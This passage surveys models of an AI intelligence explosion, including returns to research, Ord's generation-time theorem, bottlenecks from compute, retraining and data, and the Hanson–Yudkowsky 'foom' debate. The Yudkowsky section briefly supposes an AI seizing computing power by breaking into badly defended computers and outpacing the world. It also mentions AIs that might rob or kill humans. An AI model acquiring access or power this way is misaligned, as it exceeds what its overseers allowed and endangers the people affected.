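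A 2026 article in Epoch AI's newsletter gives reasons to revise the estimates both up and down. Earlier estimates for language models assumed that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, but the article's best guess is now tenfold. That change alone would roughly double r. But much of the measured progress may come from a few inventions that work better in larger training runs. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Progress of this kind might stop if computing power stopped growing, however many researchers there were. The article leans against an explosion but does not rule one out.

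Chan and colleagues cite newer central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed the work, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

### How much progress might fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden use their estimates to forecast a software-only loop. The loop begins when an AI developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. They think there is about a 60% chance that AI would then make more than three years' worth of progress, at the recent pace, in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten years' worth.

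The forecast comes from thousands of simulations, each using randomly drawn values for uncertain quantities. These include r and the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software progress becomes as soon as AI takes over the research. The assumed speed-up ranges from 2 to 32 times, with a middle value of 8. The simulations also include a ceiling on how efficient software can ever become. As software approaches the ceiling, r gradually falls to zero, so all the simulated explosions end.

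The initial speed-up matters much more to these results than acceleration does. At the middle values, progress barely accelerates, with each doubling taking about 97% as long as the last. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to growing computing power, so if software progress became eight times faster and stayed there, one year would bring four years of ordinary progress. Under their assumptions, the initial speed-up alone has about a 60% chance of being enough for three years' progress in one year, and about a 17% chance of being enough for ten. The full forecast gives almost the same chances. Someone who doubts that r is above 1 could therefore still accept most of the forecast, but someone who expects a smaller initial speed-up should reject it.

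Any estimate of the limit on training efficiency is mostly guesswork. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient. They assume that the first fully automated researchers would need about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses while growing up. They add possible gains beyond human learning, from better teaching material and from learning rules that neurons cannot physically follow. They have little confidence in their specific numbers, and they leave out growth in computing power and any radically new kind of AI.

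### Growth that accelerates without reaching infinity

In the standard model, self-accelerating growth always becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord shows that this follows from the form of the equation, not from acceleration alone.

Suppose the speed of growth is some function of the current level, f(A). The time needed for a small rise in A is the size of the rise divided by the speed. Adding up these times over all levels, from the starting point to infinity, gives the date of the singularity:

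time to infinity = ∫ dA ÷ f(A)

Growth is singular if this total is finite. The total is finite whenever f(A) is A raised to a power greater than 1, so accelerating growth is always singular in the standard model. Ord calls this power r, and it equals 1 + λ − β in the notation used here. With Kurzweil's formula, A × log(A), the total is infinite, so growth keeps accelerating but never becomes singular.

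Ord thinks a formula like Kurzweil's could arise naturally. For example, the variable A might be the number of AI researchers, who each become slightly more productive as the community grows because they have more ideas to borrow. But even a little duplicated work, or ideas becoming slightly harder to find, would upset the balance. If this were the only way to get acceleration without a singularity, Ord would consider it little more than an interesting footnote. The more important way depends on how long each round of improvement takes.

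### Generation time

Equations like these treat self-improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the "generation time".

Suppose that each generation takes three months and doubles capability. With four generations a year, capability grows 16-fold annually, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth. Now suppose that generations still take three months but multiply capability by 2, then 3, then 4, then 5, and so on. Capability grows 120-fold in the first year and about 3,000-fold in the second, so the growth rate now rises. But as long as the generation time is fixed, the system can complete only a finite number of generations by any date, each with a finite gain, so capability stays finite however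 quickly the gains increase.

Ord's theorem says exactly when growth in rounds is singular. Two conditions must both hold:

1. The generation times, added together over infinitely many rounds, come to a finite total.
2. The improvements, added together over the same rounds, come to infinity.

Ord calls the first condition the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many steps in a finite time. The proof is short. If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. If the second fails, capability stays below some limit even after infinitely many rounds. If both hold, capability passes every level within the sum of the generation times, which is finite.

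Doing very well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth generation takes 12/n months, so the first takes 12 months, the second 6 and the third 4. Ten thousand generations then take almost ten years, and the total keeps rising without limit, so growth cannot be singular no matter how much each generation improves on the last. If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. Growth is then singular even if each generation adds the same small amount.

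This makes doubling time a poor test for singular growth. If each generation improves by a larger factor than the last, the average doubling time shrinks towards zero even if every generation takes three months. In the first case in the table above, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the twentieth doubling takes about a week. If new systems still took three months to develop, each would have to be more than 4,000 times as efficient as the one before to keep up with that curve. Unless development becomes much shorter, the equation stops being a good description.

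Developers can reduce the generation time, such as by making training more efficient, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that they can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology might take decades to develop, and a better method for the main stage of training takes months, while an AI agent can rewrite its own tools and instructions in seconds. But the fastest improvements change only a small part of the system, so their gains soon run out unless other parts improve too, much as the language model inside the Darwin Gödel Machine limited what its agents could achieve.

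### The phases of an explosion

Ord describes the course an intelligence explosion might take if generation times have a minimum. At first, people do all the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. The growth rate rises only while AI is taking over more of the work and generation times are falling.

Once AI does all the research and the generation time is near its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, improvements become scarce, growth slows, and capability levels off. This assumes that each generation improves on the last by about the same factor. If each generation instead added a fixed amount, capability would grow linearly in the third phase.

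Capability might level off well short of the best possible mind. Silicon chips might reach their limits, or neural networks might be a poor design compared with some alternative. There might also be too little training data for some skills, especially knowledge that people never write down. Two intelligence explosions starting from different systems could therefore end at different levels. Ord warns against assuming that the resulting minds would be perfectly rational or know everything.

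Ord's theorem describes what happens after infinitely many rounds, but any real explosion would have finitely many. A singular curve and one that merely accelerates could be almost identical until AI far surpasses people. So the theorem is only weak evidence against a dangerous explosion. It is a better reason to watch how long each loop takes, because it suggests that growth will stop accelerating when developers can no longer shorten the loop.

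### Why measurements cannot settle the question

In Ord's example, capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If that pattern continued, capability would roughly follow the curve e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. In the standard model, however, the same growth rates would mean that a singularity was coming.

More months of data would not settle whether growth is singular, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop, and slow growth can be followed by faster growth. A measured r above 1 is evidence that growth may be accelerating towards a singularity, and a value below 1 is evidence against it, but neither is conclusive unless researchers already know the form of the equation.

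Tiny differences in the exponent can also lead to opposite outcomes. If the speed of growth is proportional to A^0.999, A eventually grows roughly as the thousandth power of time and is always finite, but if it is proportional to A^1.001, A becomes infinite in a finite time. No measurement of AI progress is anywhere near accurate enough to tell these two cases apart.

Ord also suggests tracking whether the returns are rising or falling, and how quickly and how far the generation time could shrink. He says governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, both for the main stage of training and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. Generation times are easier to measure than intelligence, and a lower limit on them would rule out singular growth.

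### Efficiency, intelligence and the choice of scale

The A in the standard model measures efficiency, not intelligence. When it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally able researcher. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He treats it as a rough lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more useful. Forethought tries to include such gains in its adjusted estimates by estimating how many extra copies would speed up research by the same amount. This method works only if enough copies can substitute for a more intelligent researcher.

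Modelling intelligence directly would require a way to measure it, and researchers disagree about what to measure. Most AI tests count how many tasks a system can do. Chollet thinks intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so by his definition a system that needed less training to reach the same score would be more intelligent. Yudkowsky usually defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means finding ways to reach goals in many different fields without using much computation.

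Agreeing on which of two systems is more intelligent doesn't settle how much more intelligent it is. The same progress can be correctly described as linear or exponential, depending on the scale. In chess, for example, a 400-point lead in Elo rating means roughly ten-to-one odds of winning. A program that gains 40 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 26% a year.

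The choice of scale also affects arguments about diminishing returns. Yudkowsky notes that multiplying a chess program's computing power by a constant factor adds only a constant number of Elo points. Each step then takes ever more effort, which looks like evidence that self-improvement would fizzle. But if strength is measured by the odds of winning, the same increase in computing power multiplies it by a constant factor, which looks much less discouraging.

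Whether growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date, depends only partly on the scale used to measure it. If a quantity reaches infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does too, so switching between odds and Elo ratings makes no difference. With other pairs of measures, one can become infinite while the other stays finite. A system that fails once in 100 tasks is 99% reliable, and one that fails once in 1,000 is 99.9% reliable. If a system stops failing altogether, the average number of tasks between failures becomes infinite, but its reliability only reaches 100%. This kind of infinity is physically possible, and the system might still be unable to do anything outside the test.

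Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help an AI improve AI software from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow kind, so software efficiency could double every few weeks while the same systems improved slowly at running a company or treating patients.

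## What could slow the process: experiments, computing power, training time and data

In January 2011, after a workshop on intelligence explosions, the futurist Anders Sandberg asked an email discussion group what most limits how fast intelligence can amplify itself. Sandberg suggested seven possible answers:

1. The economy's growth rate
2. The availability of investment
3. The need to gather information through experiments and contact with the world
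4. The complexity of the software
5. A shortage of suitable hardware
6. Bandwidth
7. Delays due to the speed of light

Loosemore and Goertzel considered these seven possible limits in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* and concluded that none would prevent an explosion. Their answers on bandwidth and the speed of light are fairly convincing, since signal delays within a mind leave room for a thousandfold speed-up. A shortage of hardware would mainly slow the early stages, when few copies could run. They expect governments and companies to supply the money as soon as a working prototype exists. Experiments and software complexity still need to be considered.

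Loosemore and Goertzel argue that a machine that understands its own program as well as a person does should be able to improve it further than people have. It could connect directly to programming tools, including ones that check code by formal proof. In a reply printed with their chapter, the futurist Peter Bishop questions whether the machine would understand its own program that well. If it is a neural network, its builders may never understand why it makes the judgments it does, and the machine may not either.

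Developers already improve neural networks without that kind of understanding, so complexity alone is unlikely to stop the process. But complexity makes progress depend more on experiments, because someone who can't predict what a change will do has to try it.

### Amdahl's law

Faster thinking shortens only the part of research that consists of thinking. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar point about computers in 1967. Adding processors speeds up only the part of a program they can share, so the rest soon takes up most of the running time.

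Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 90 are thinking and 10 are waiting for results. If the researchers think 1,000 times faster, the thinking takes about two hours, but the waiting still takes ten days. The project finishes 9.9 times sooner, and even unlimited thinking speed could make it only 10 times faster. In general, if waiting takes up a share w of the time and thinking becomes s times faster:

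speed-up of the whole project = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Unlimited thinking speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 9.9 times | 500 times | 1,000 times |

Yudkowsky's guess that thinking a thousand times faster might speed up AI research fiftyfold fits a waiting share of about 2%.

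Amdahl's law limits the speed of research but doesn't stop it. The limit holds if researchers keep working in the same way, which fast thinkers probably wouldn't. If a ten-day test seemed to last 27 years, they would put far more thought into choosing it and finding a quicker one, so they might learn more from each test. But the share of research time spent waiting for tests could also rise, if the easy questions ran out and the remaining ones needed longer tests.

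### Experiments in the physical world

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in a 2008 essay that people who expect a sudden explosion of intelligence are guilty of "thinkism", the mistaken belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. A brilliant mind can't work out how to slow human ageing from existing papers, because they don't contain the necessary facts. Someone has to study cells, animals and people, which all age at their own pace. Physicists also need particle colliders, however clever they are. Simulations can replace some experiments, but only where researchers already know enough to program them correctly.

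Loosemore and Goertzel accept that some experiments can't be hurried, but argue that nobody knows in advance which ones. A researcher studying how to make chips might wait for a silicon crystal to grow, while a cleverer one might get the same information from a tiny, quick experiment.

They also point out that companies complain that good scientists are expensive and scarce, not that natural processes are slow. If more scientists would speed up research, some of them would presumably find faster ways to experiment. It would be a strange coincidence if laboratories had run short of talent just as they reached the physical limit on how fast experiments can run.

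This is a good argument that more and better scientists would speed up research today, but it is much weaker evidence about a thousandfold increase in thinking speed. A human scientist has little reason to complain about a week's wait, because they can spend it writing a paper or planning the next test. For a scientist who thought 1,000 times faster, the same week would amount to about 19 years of thinking time.

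How much this matters depends on which part of a mind the researchers want to improve:

| Work | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|
| Learning algorithms, network designs and training methods | Computation |
| The layout of a new chip | Computation, then months of manufacturing |
| A new way of making chips | Experiments with materials, then new machinery and factories |
| Emulating a particular brain | Scans of tissue and recordings from living cells |
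| Skills that involve people or physical objects | Practice in the world, or a good simulation of it |

Kelly's argument is therefore strong against a loop that relies on new hardware, because physical work limits the speed of every round. It also gives a reason to expect brain emulation to start late. It is much weaker against the software-only loop, in which AIs improve algorithms and training on existing chips. Loosemore and Goertzel suggest that a machine unable to improve its software could develop faster hardware instead, but this would move the work to the loop where Kelly's argument is stronger.

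### Whether more researchers can replace more chips

In AI research, an experiment usually means training a network to see whether some change helps, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power on experiments and 10% on the final training of its products. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

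The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of chips. If σ is 2, a company will use four times as many chips per researcher as before. If σ is 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as many, because chips are a poor replacement for people.

The same number determines what happens when researchers become plentiful and chips do not. This table uses the standard formula and assumes that researchers and chips start out equally important:

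| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the research effort | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 2.4 times | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | no limit |

When σ is below 1, there is a ceiling, and the shortage of chips eventually limits the pace. A σ of 0.71 is close to an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which sceptics at Epoch AI have used to argue that a software-only explosion would soon stall.

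Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for growth with the chips held fixed. If σ is above 1, growth accelerates when the returns to research, r, exceed 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is below 1, growth can accelerate without limit only if each discovery makes the next one easier, by so much that a fixed number of human researchers would have been enough to cause an explosion. They find this fairly implausible.

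When σ is exactly 1, r is multiplied by labour's share of research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put the share of computing power at about two-thirds, which cuts their estimates of r to a third and leaves all of them below 1. Davidson and Houlden's adjustment for the same problem lowered r only from 4 to 3. If they had cut r to a third instead, their final estimate would be about 0.5 rather than 1.2.

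### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data contain 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the rental price of chips and the amount of computing power used for research.

Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their research money on it. If computing power were a poor substitute for researchers, that share should have fallen. This comparison gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which means that researchers and computing power can easily replace each other.

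Whitfill and Wu then assumed that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. By this measure, companies were spending a larger share of their money on experiments while the price rose, as buyers do when they have no good alternative. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

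Neither estimate is reliable. The first uses better data, but adding the size of the largest training runs to the calculation changed the answer, which should not have happened if the model were right. The second relies on a rough assumption that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That ratio comes from a 2024 press report about OpenAI and is hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% went to experiments, though the two may define training differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the second estimate, but the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much over the years.

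### The case that chips will not hold research back

Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), argues against applying estimates of σ from the rest of the economy. Most of them describe what happens within a year or so when a factory hires more workers, and the ratio of workers to machines in the data typically varies only about twofold. An intelligence explosion might change that ratio by a factor of thousands. Over longer periods σ seems to be closer to 1, perhaps because companies find new ways of working that suit the workers and machines they have. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs might find such ways of working in days or weeks.

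The economic estimates also describe the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher, instead of average. The median answer was six times. Davidson also finds the implied ceilings hard to believe. A σ of 0.5 would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers could only double the speed of progress, yet with abundant talent, a company could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and make every piece of software more efficient.

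Davidson's strongest argument is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments on networks of a given ability. Because both inputs grow together, it no longer matters whether one can replace the other, and the condition for acceleration is again that r is above 1.

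This works only if experiments on small networks are informative enough. If a useful experiment always takes, say, 1% of the company's computing power, the company can't run more of them by improving its software. Davidson replies that the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs has fallen sharply over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips. If these experiments were that important, algorithms should have improved more slowly as a result, and apparently they didn't.

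Davidson concludes that σ for AI research probably lies between 0.83 and 1, and that chips would hardly hold back the early stages. The claim about chips seems too optimistic, because in the table, 1,000 times the researchers increases effort only tenfold if σ is 0.83 and 32-fold if σ is 1. His overall estimate is more cautious, with a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

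### Ideas that work only at large scale

Davidson's reply about large experiments assumes that algorithms kept improving at the same pace. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

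Researchers took a small modern transformer, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer components had saved less than half of the computing power. Together, the components they tested gave a gain of less than tenfold. Published estimates for other inventions multiplied this by less than ten, for a total improvement of less than a hundredfold at small scale.

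They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network for processing language, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing power. If that trend continued up to the largest training runs of 2023, the switch to transformers would have made training 352 times more efficient. A better balance between network size and the amount of training data, which also helps more at large scale, would give another 3.7-fold gain. With smaller improvements, the total gain comes to about 3,400-fold, and these two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. In a very small training run, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

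Much of what looks like a steady stream of new ideas may come from using a few ideas with more and more chips. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. In one calculation, a series of ever larger modern networks improves by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs of the same scale, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers of that scale.

Gundlach and colleagues add that a shortage of computing power could make good ideas harder to discover. An invention that greatly improves a large network may have little effect on a small one, or even make it worse, so researchers who can run only small tests will discard it.

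They extrapolated a long way from their experiments, since the largest network they trained had 29 million adjustable numbers and leading language models have many billions. They did not test better training data themselves, and they left out developments since 2023, including the training methods behind reasoning models. Small errors in their estimate of how the LSTM improves with size could change the totals considerably, but the two main changes still accounted for most of the gain when they varied this estimate by 25%.

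Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual model is wrong to treat algorithms and computing power as independent. They illustrate the alternative with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or compute, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 unless compute also increases.

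But they also suggest that researchers may have found ideas that work at large scale because those were the ideas they were looking for. Companies that expected to have ten times as many chips in a few years had little reason to search for methods suited to a fixed number. AIs limited to a fixed number of chips would have a strong incentive to look for such methods, and might find many. University researchers with small budgets already do some of this work. Chan and colleagues list other possible ways around the limit, such as using small experiments to better predict large-scale results, and making progress without experiments.

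For a software-only loop, a shortage of chips is the most serious of these obstacles. If σ is below 1 and useful experiments can't be made to use less computing power, the shortage caps research effort, and growth slows as ideas become harder to find. New chips would raise the cap, but only as fast as factories can make them.

### How to find out

Ho and Whitfill think that further argument over existing data would add little, and that researchers should run experiments. A company could give different teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and see how many improvements each team finds. It could also check how often methods that work in small networks still work in large ones.

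Cunningham and colleagues would also vary the amount of labour, and suggest using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. A company may also be able to run a thousand times as many agents for a trial, whereas it couldn't hire a thousand times as many people. An increase that large would make σ easier to estimate. Ten times the labour would produce 2.8 times the progress if σ were 0.83 and 3.2 times if it were 1, and no real trial could tell these results apart. With a thousand times the labour, the predictions are 10 times and 32 times.

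To decide between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, the company would then have to try the winning ideas in a training run close to the largest size. If ideas from teams with many researchers and few chips still worked at that scale, the higher estimate would be much more plausible. Only a few companies could afford this test. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheap substitute, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

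### Training time

A better training method doesn't help the AIs that discovered it until someone has trained a new network with it. Training is a long series of small adjustments, each starting from the result of the one before, so it takes time even with plenty of chips. Training a leading system takes about three months, which would seem like 250 years to minds thinking 1,000 times faster than humans.

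In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson uses a simple calculation to estimate how much retraining would slow an explosion. In one scenario without retraining, software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the training run must also become twice as fast, which developers can achieve by using a sixth doubling to train an equally capable network with half the computation. The pace then doubles after every six efficiency doublings instead of five, a small delay. Retraining has the most effect in the most extreme scenarios, where the pace would otherwise double after every efficiency doubling and now takes two.

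This calculation assumes that developers shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. Davidson also modelled what would happen if AI took over research while training runs were still long. The table shows how many months pass in this model before capability becomes infinite, which in reality would mean reaching some other limit:

| Doublings of software efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
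|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long in these versions, but progress still accelerates. They already include one workaround, in which half of the chips keep training the existing network while the other half search for better methods. Other improvements need no retraining. Developers can give a network better instructions and tools or make it run more efficiently, and they can edit an emulation directly, without making it grow up again.

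All the estimates assume that training can keep getting faster if developers use enough chips at once. If there is a limit, each generation takes at least some minimum time, and by Ord's result growth then can't reach infinity at a finite date. But a limit of one new generation a month would still allow an extremely fast explosion by human standards.

### Where new training data would come from

Today's networks learn mostly from human writing, but some of their training data now comes from practice in virtual environments. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares these environments to video games for AI. An AI can play such a game billions of times and learn from its score. The program AlphaZero mastered chess after four hours of playing against itself.

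Davidson thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the start of a software-only intelligence explosion (*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, Forethought, 2026). AI systems have plenty of code to learn from, but few records of good judgment in choosing research projects. If practice on one kind of task continues to help only a little with others, companies may have to build separate exercises for most parts of AI research.

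Davidson expects two further problems once AIs match human researchers. First, companies have improved their training data by hiring experts to demonstrate difficult work. When AI surpasses the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. Second, AIs understand current methods partly because people have written millions of articles and programs that use them. A method that an AI has just invented will have no such examples, so the next generation of AIs may understand it poorly. He calls the extra effort needed to make up for this a "paradigm tax".

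He would be surprised if such problems made an explosion take more than twice as long, and he doesn't expect them to stop it accelerating. If three rounds would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so the process still accelerates. This depends on every round being delayed by the same percentage. If each new method was further from anything people had written about, the first round might take 1.5 times as long, the second 3 times and the third 6 times. Every round would then take 18 months, and the process would no longer accelerate.

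Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, is more pessimistic about what AIs could achieve inside a data centre. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.) Reed argues that AIs become good at what they can practise, and that for most work the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing it. For example, language models can write well about strategy in the card game Dominion without playing it well. Programming is an exception because the code is itself the work.

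Reed also does not think that AIs could simulate the missing practice. A product's success depends on what millions of customers want, and nobody knows that until the customers have had a chance to choose. An AI could learn such things only by working in the economy, at the economy's pace.

Davidson agrees that AIs will eventually need data from real workplaces, but thinks they will need little of it. He expects them first to invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. If 1,000 people in one occupation then recorded their work for four months, the AIs would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. Davidson points out that the same learning algorithm can master both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. He adds that human brains can learn physics, though they evolved for hunting and gathering. Reed doubts that AIs could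 recognise a good general learning algorithm without trying it on a wide range of real problems.

Developers could run a partial test now by designing a learning algorithm using only programming and mathematics, then measuring how quickly it learns accounting software or an unfamiliar game. Fast learning would support Davidson, though Reed could still argue that dealing with customers or political opponents is different. Even if Reed is right, AI research might accelerate, since much of it is programming. A shortage of real-world data would then limit how broad the resulting intelligence could become.

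### Slow tests and misleading ones

Selection can't go faster than the tests it relies on. Suppose a developer can test 12,000 variants of a mind in a year. If each test takes a month, it can test 1,000 at a time and complete 12 rounds. The best of 1,000 averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so if every winner becomes the starting point for the next round, the total gain is about 39 standard deviations. If each test takes a day, the developer can test 33 at a time and complete 365 rounds. The best of 33 averages only about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, but the total gain is over 750. Real improvements would run out long before that, but the comparison shows why shortening each test helps more than testing more variants at once.

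Tests also have to measure real ability. If scores correlate with it at only 0.5, each round of selection improves ability, on average, by half as much as the scores suggest. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that pass an automatic test. An AI that chose its successors by such a test might make much less progress than it appeared to.

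A group of AIs would probably improve the easily tested parts of a mind first. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could cause a brief spurt of growth. Suppose that half the cost of training comes from calculations that a computer can time exactly, and half from a network design that developers can judge only in large, slow trials. Even if the AIs eliminated the first half, training would become only twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room for improvement, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best double its speed.

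Minds that think faster can finish some tests sooner, such as sets of puzzles, but faster thinking doesn't shorten a test that involves human patients or customers, or a human supervisor who wants to see how a system behaves over several months. These slow tests limit how fast self-improvement can go only if developers wait for the results. A company in a close race might not wait, and any fault the test would have found could then pass into the next generation.

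## Whether one group could grow alone or only with an economy behind it

AI researchers depend on chips, tests and data that often come from other people. How much they rely on others affects who would share in an intelligence explosion. In a local explosion, one company, or even one machine, improves itself fast enough to leave everyone else far behind. In a shared explosion, many groups improve together by trading with and copying each other, and much of the economy grows with them.

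Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about which is more likely in a series of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, published the posts as a book, with contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden rise in capability.)

### Hanson: improvements come from many people

Hanson imagines a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that help improve each other. It plans to keep improving them in private until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asks what it would take to convince an investor that this could work. Bursts of mutual improvement happen, but they usually run out quickly. He counts at most three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

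The closest real case Hanson knows of is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and linked text to an audience of a thousand. Engelbart never expected to take over the world, but he did expect his team to go far. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thinks this is because a good tool takes thousands of small improvements besides the main ideas, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

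Hanson also argues that a winner's lead is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when each win makes the next one easier. It is smaller when competitors buy parts from each other, follow the same standards and learn each other's secrets. Humans left chimpanzees far behind because useful genes hardly ever cross from one species to another. Farming and industry gave their inventors much smaller leads because other people could copy them. He expects knowledge about AI to leak in the same way.

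He distrusts equations that predict infinite growth from two quantities that speed each other up. In a real economy, dozens of such loops operate at once alongside diminishing returns, and together they usually produce steady exponential growth. He thinks people should test a new theory on familiar cases before using it to predict the distant future.

### Yudkowsky: a mind can use its own discoveries at once

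Yudkowsky objects to treating a computer mouse like a larger prefrontal cortex. The mouse helped Engelbart's team but didn't change their brains. An AI that discovered a better way of thinking could build it into itself and immediately use it to look for the next one. He also questions judging by familiar cases. He imagines an observer who had seen only evolution, which takes hundreds of thousands of years to produce a complex new organ. That observer would have found it absurd that humans might design complex machines within centuries.

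He describes several ways slow progress could suddenly become fast. An AI might need 50 years to make its planned changes, but then get 10,000 times as much computing power by renting it or breaking into badly defended computers. Even if this makes it only ten times better at improving itself, the 50 years become five, and every later improvement runs on all the new hardware. Another sudden gain could come when the AI understands the theory of AI as well as its builders do.

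Yudkowsky expects these gains to stay where they arise. AI programs in 2008 had incompatible designs and almost never exchanged what they had learned. Even two copies of one program would store knowledge about apples differently if they learned it separately. A program could therefore change its own code much more easily than sell the change to a program with a different design. He thinks humans would miss out even if AIs learned to trade improvements, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. Hanson answers that AIs would need property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and could not easily rob or kill humans without endangering those rights.

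By the end, Hanson thought the dispute came down to how many powerful ideas about the design of minds remained undiscovered, and how quickly someone could find them. Twenty ideas that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, which he considered far too little for one project to overtake the world. He saw little sign of such a series of ideas in AI research, where people mostly rearranged a few old designs.

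Later events partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky argued that human-like performance at a job such as biology research would require a mind that could learn many other jobs, and developers later built general systems. But several companies built them, largely from the same published design, and they sell access to the results, which is closer to Hanson's picture. Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes account for most of the measured gain in training efficiency, which suggests that big ideas matter more than Hanson thought. However, the inventors published both changes, so competitors could use them too. Large teams have also kept raising capability by using enormous amounts of hardware. Yudkowsky had called that path possible but unlikely, and said it would count somewhat against his view.

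### Hanson's economy of emulations

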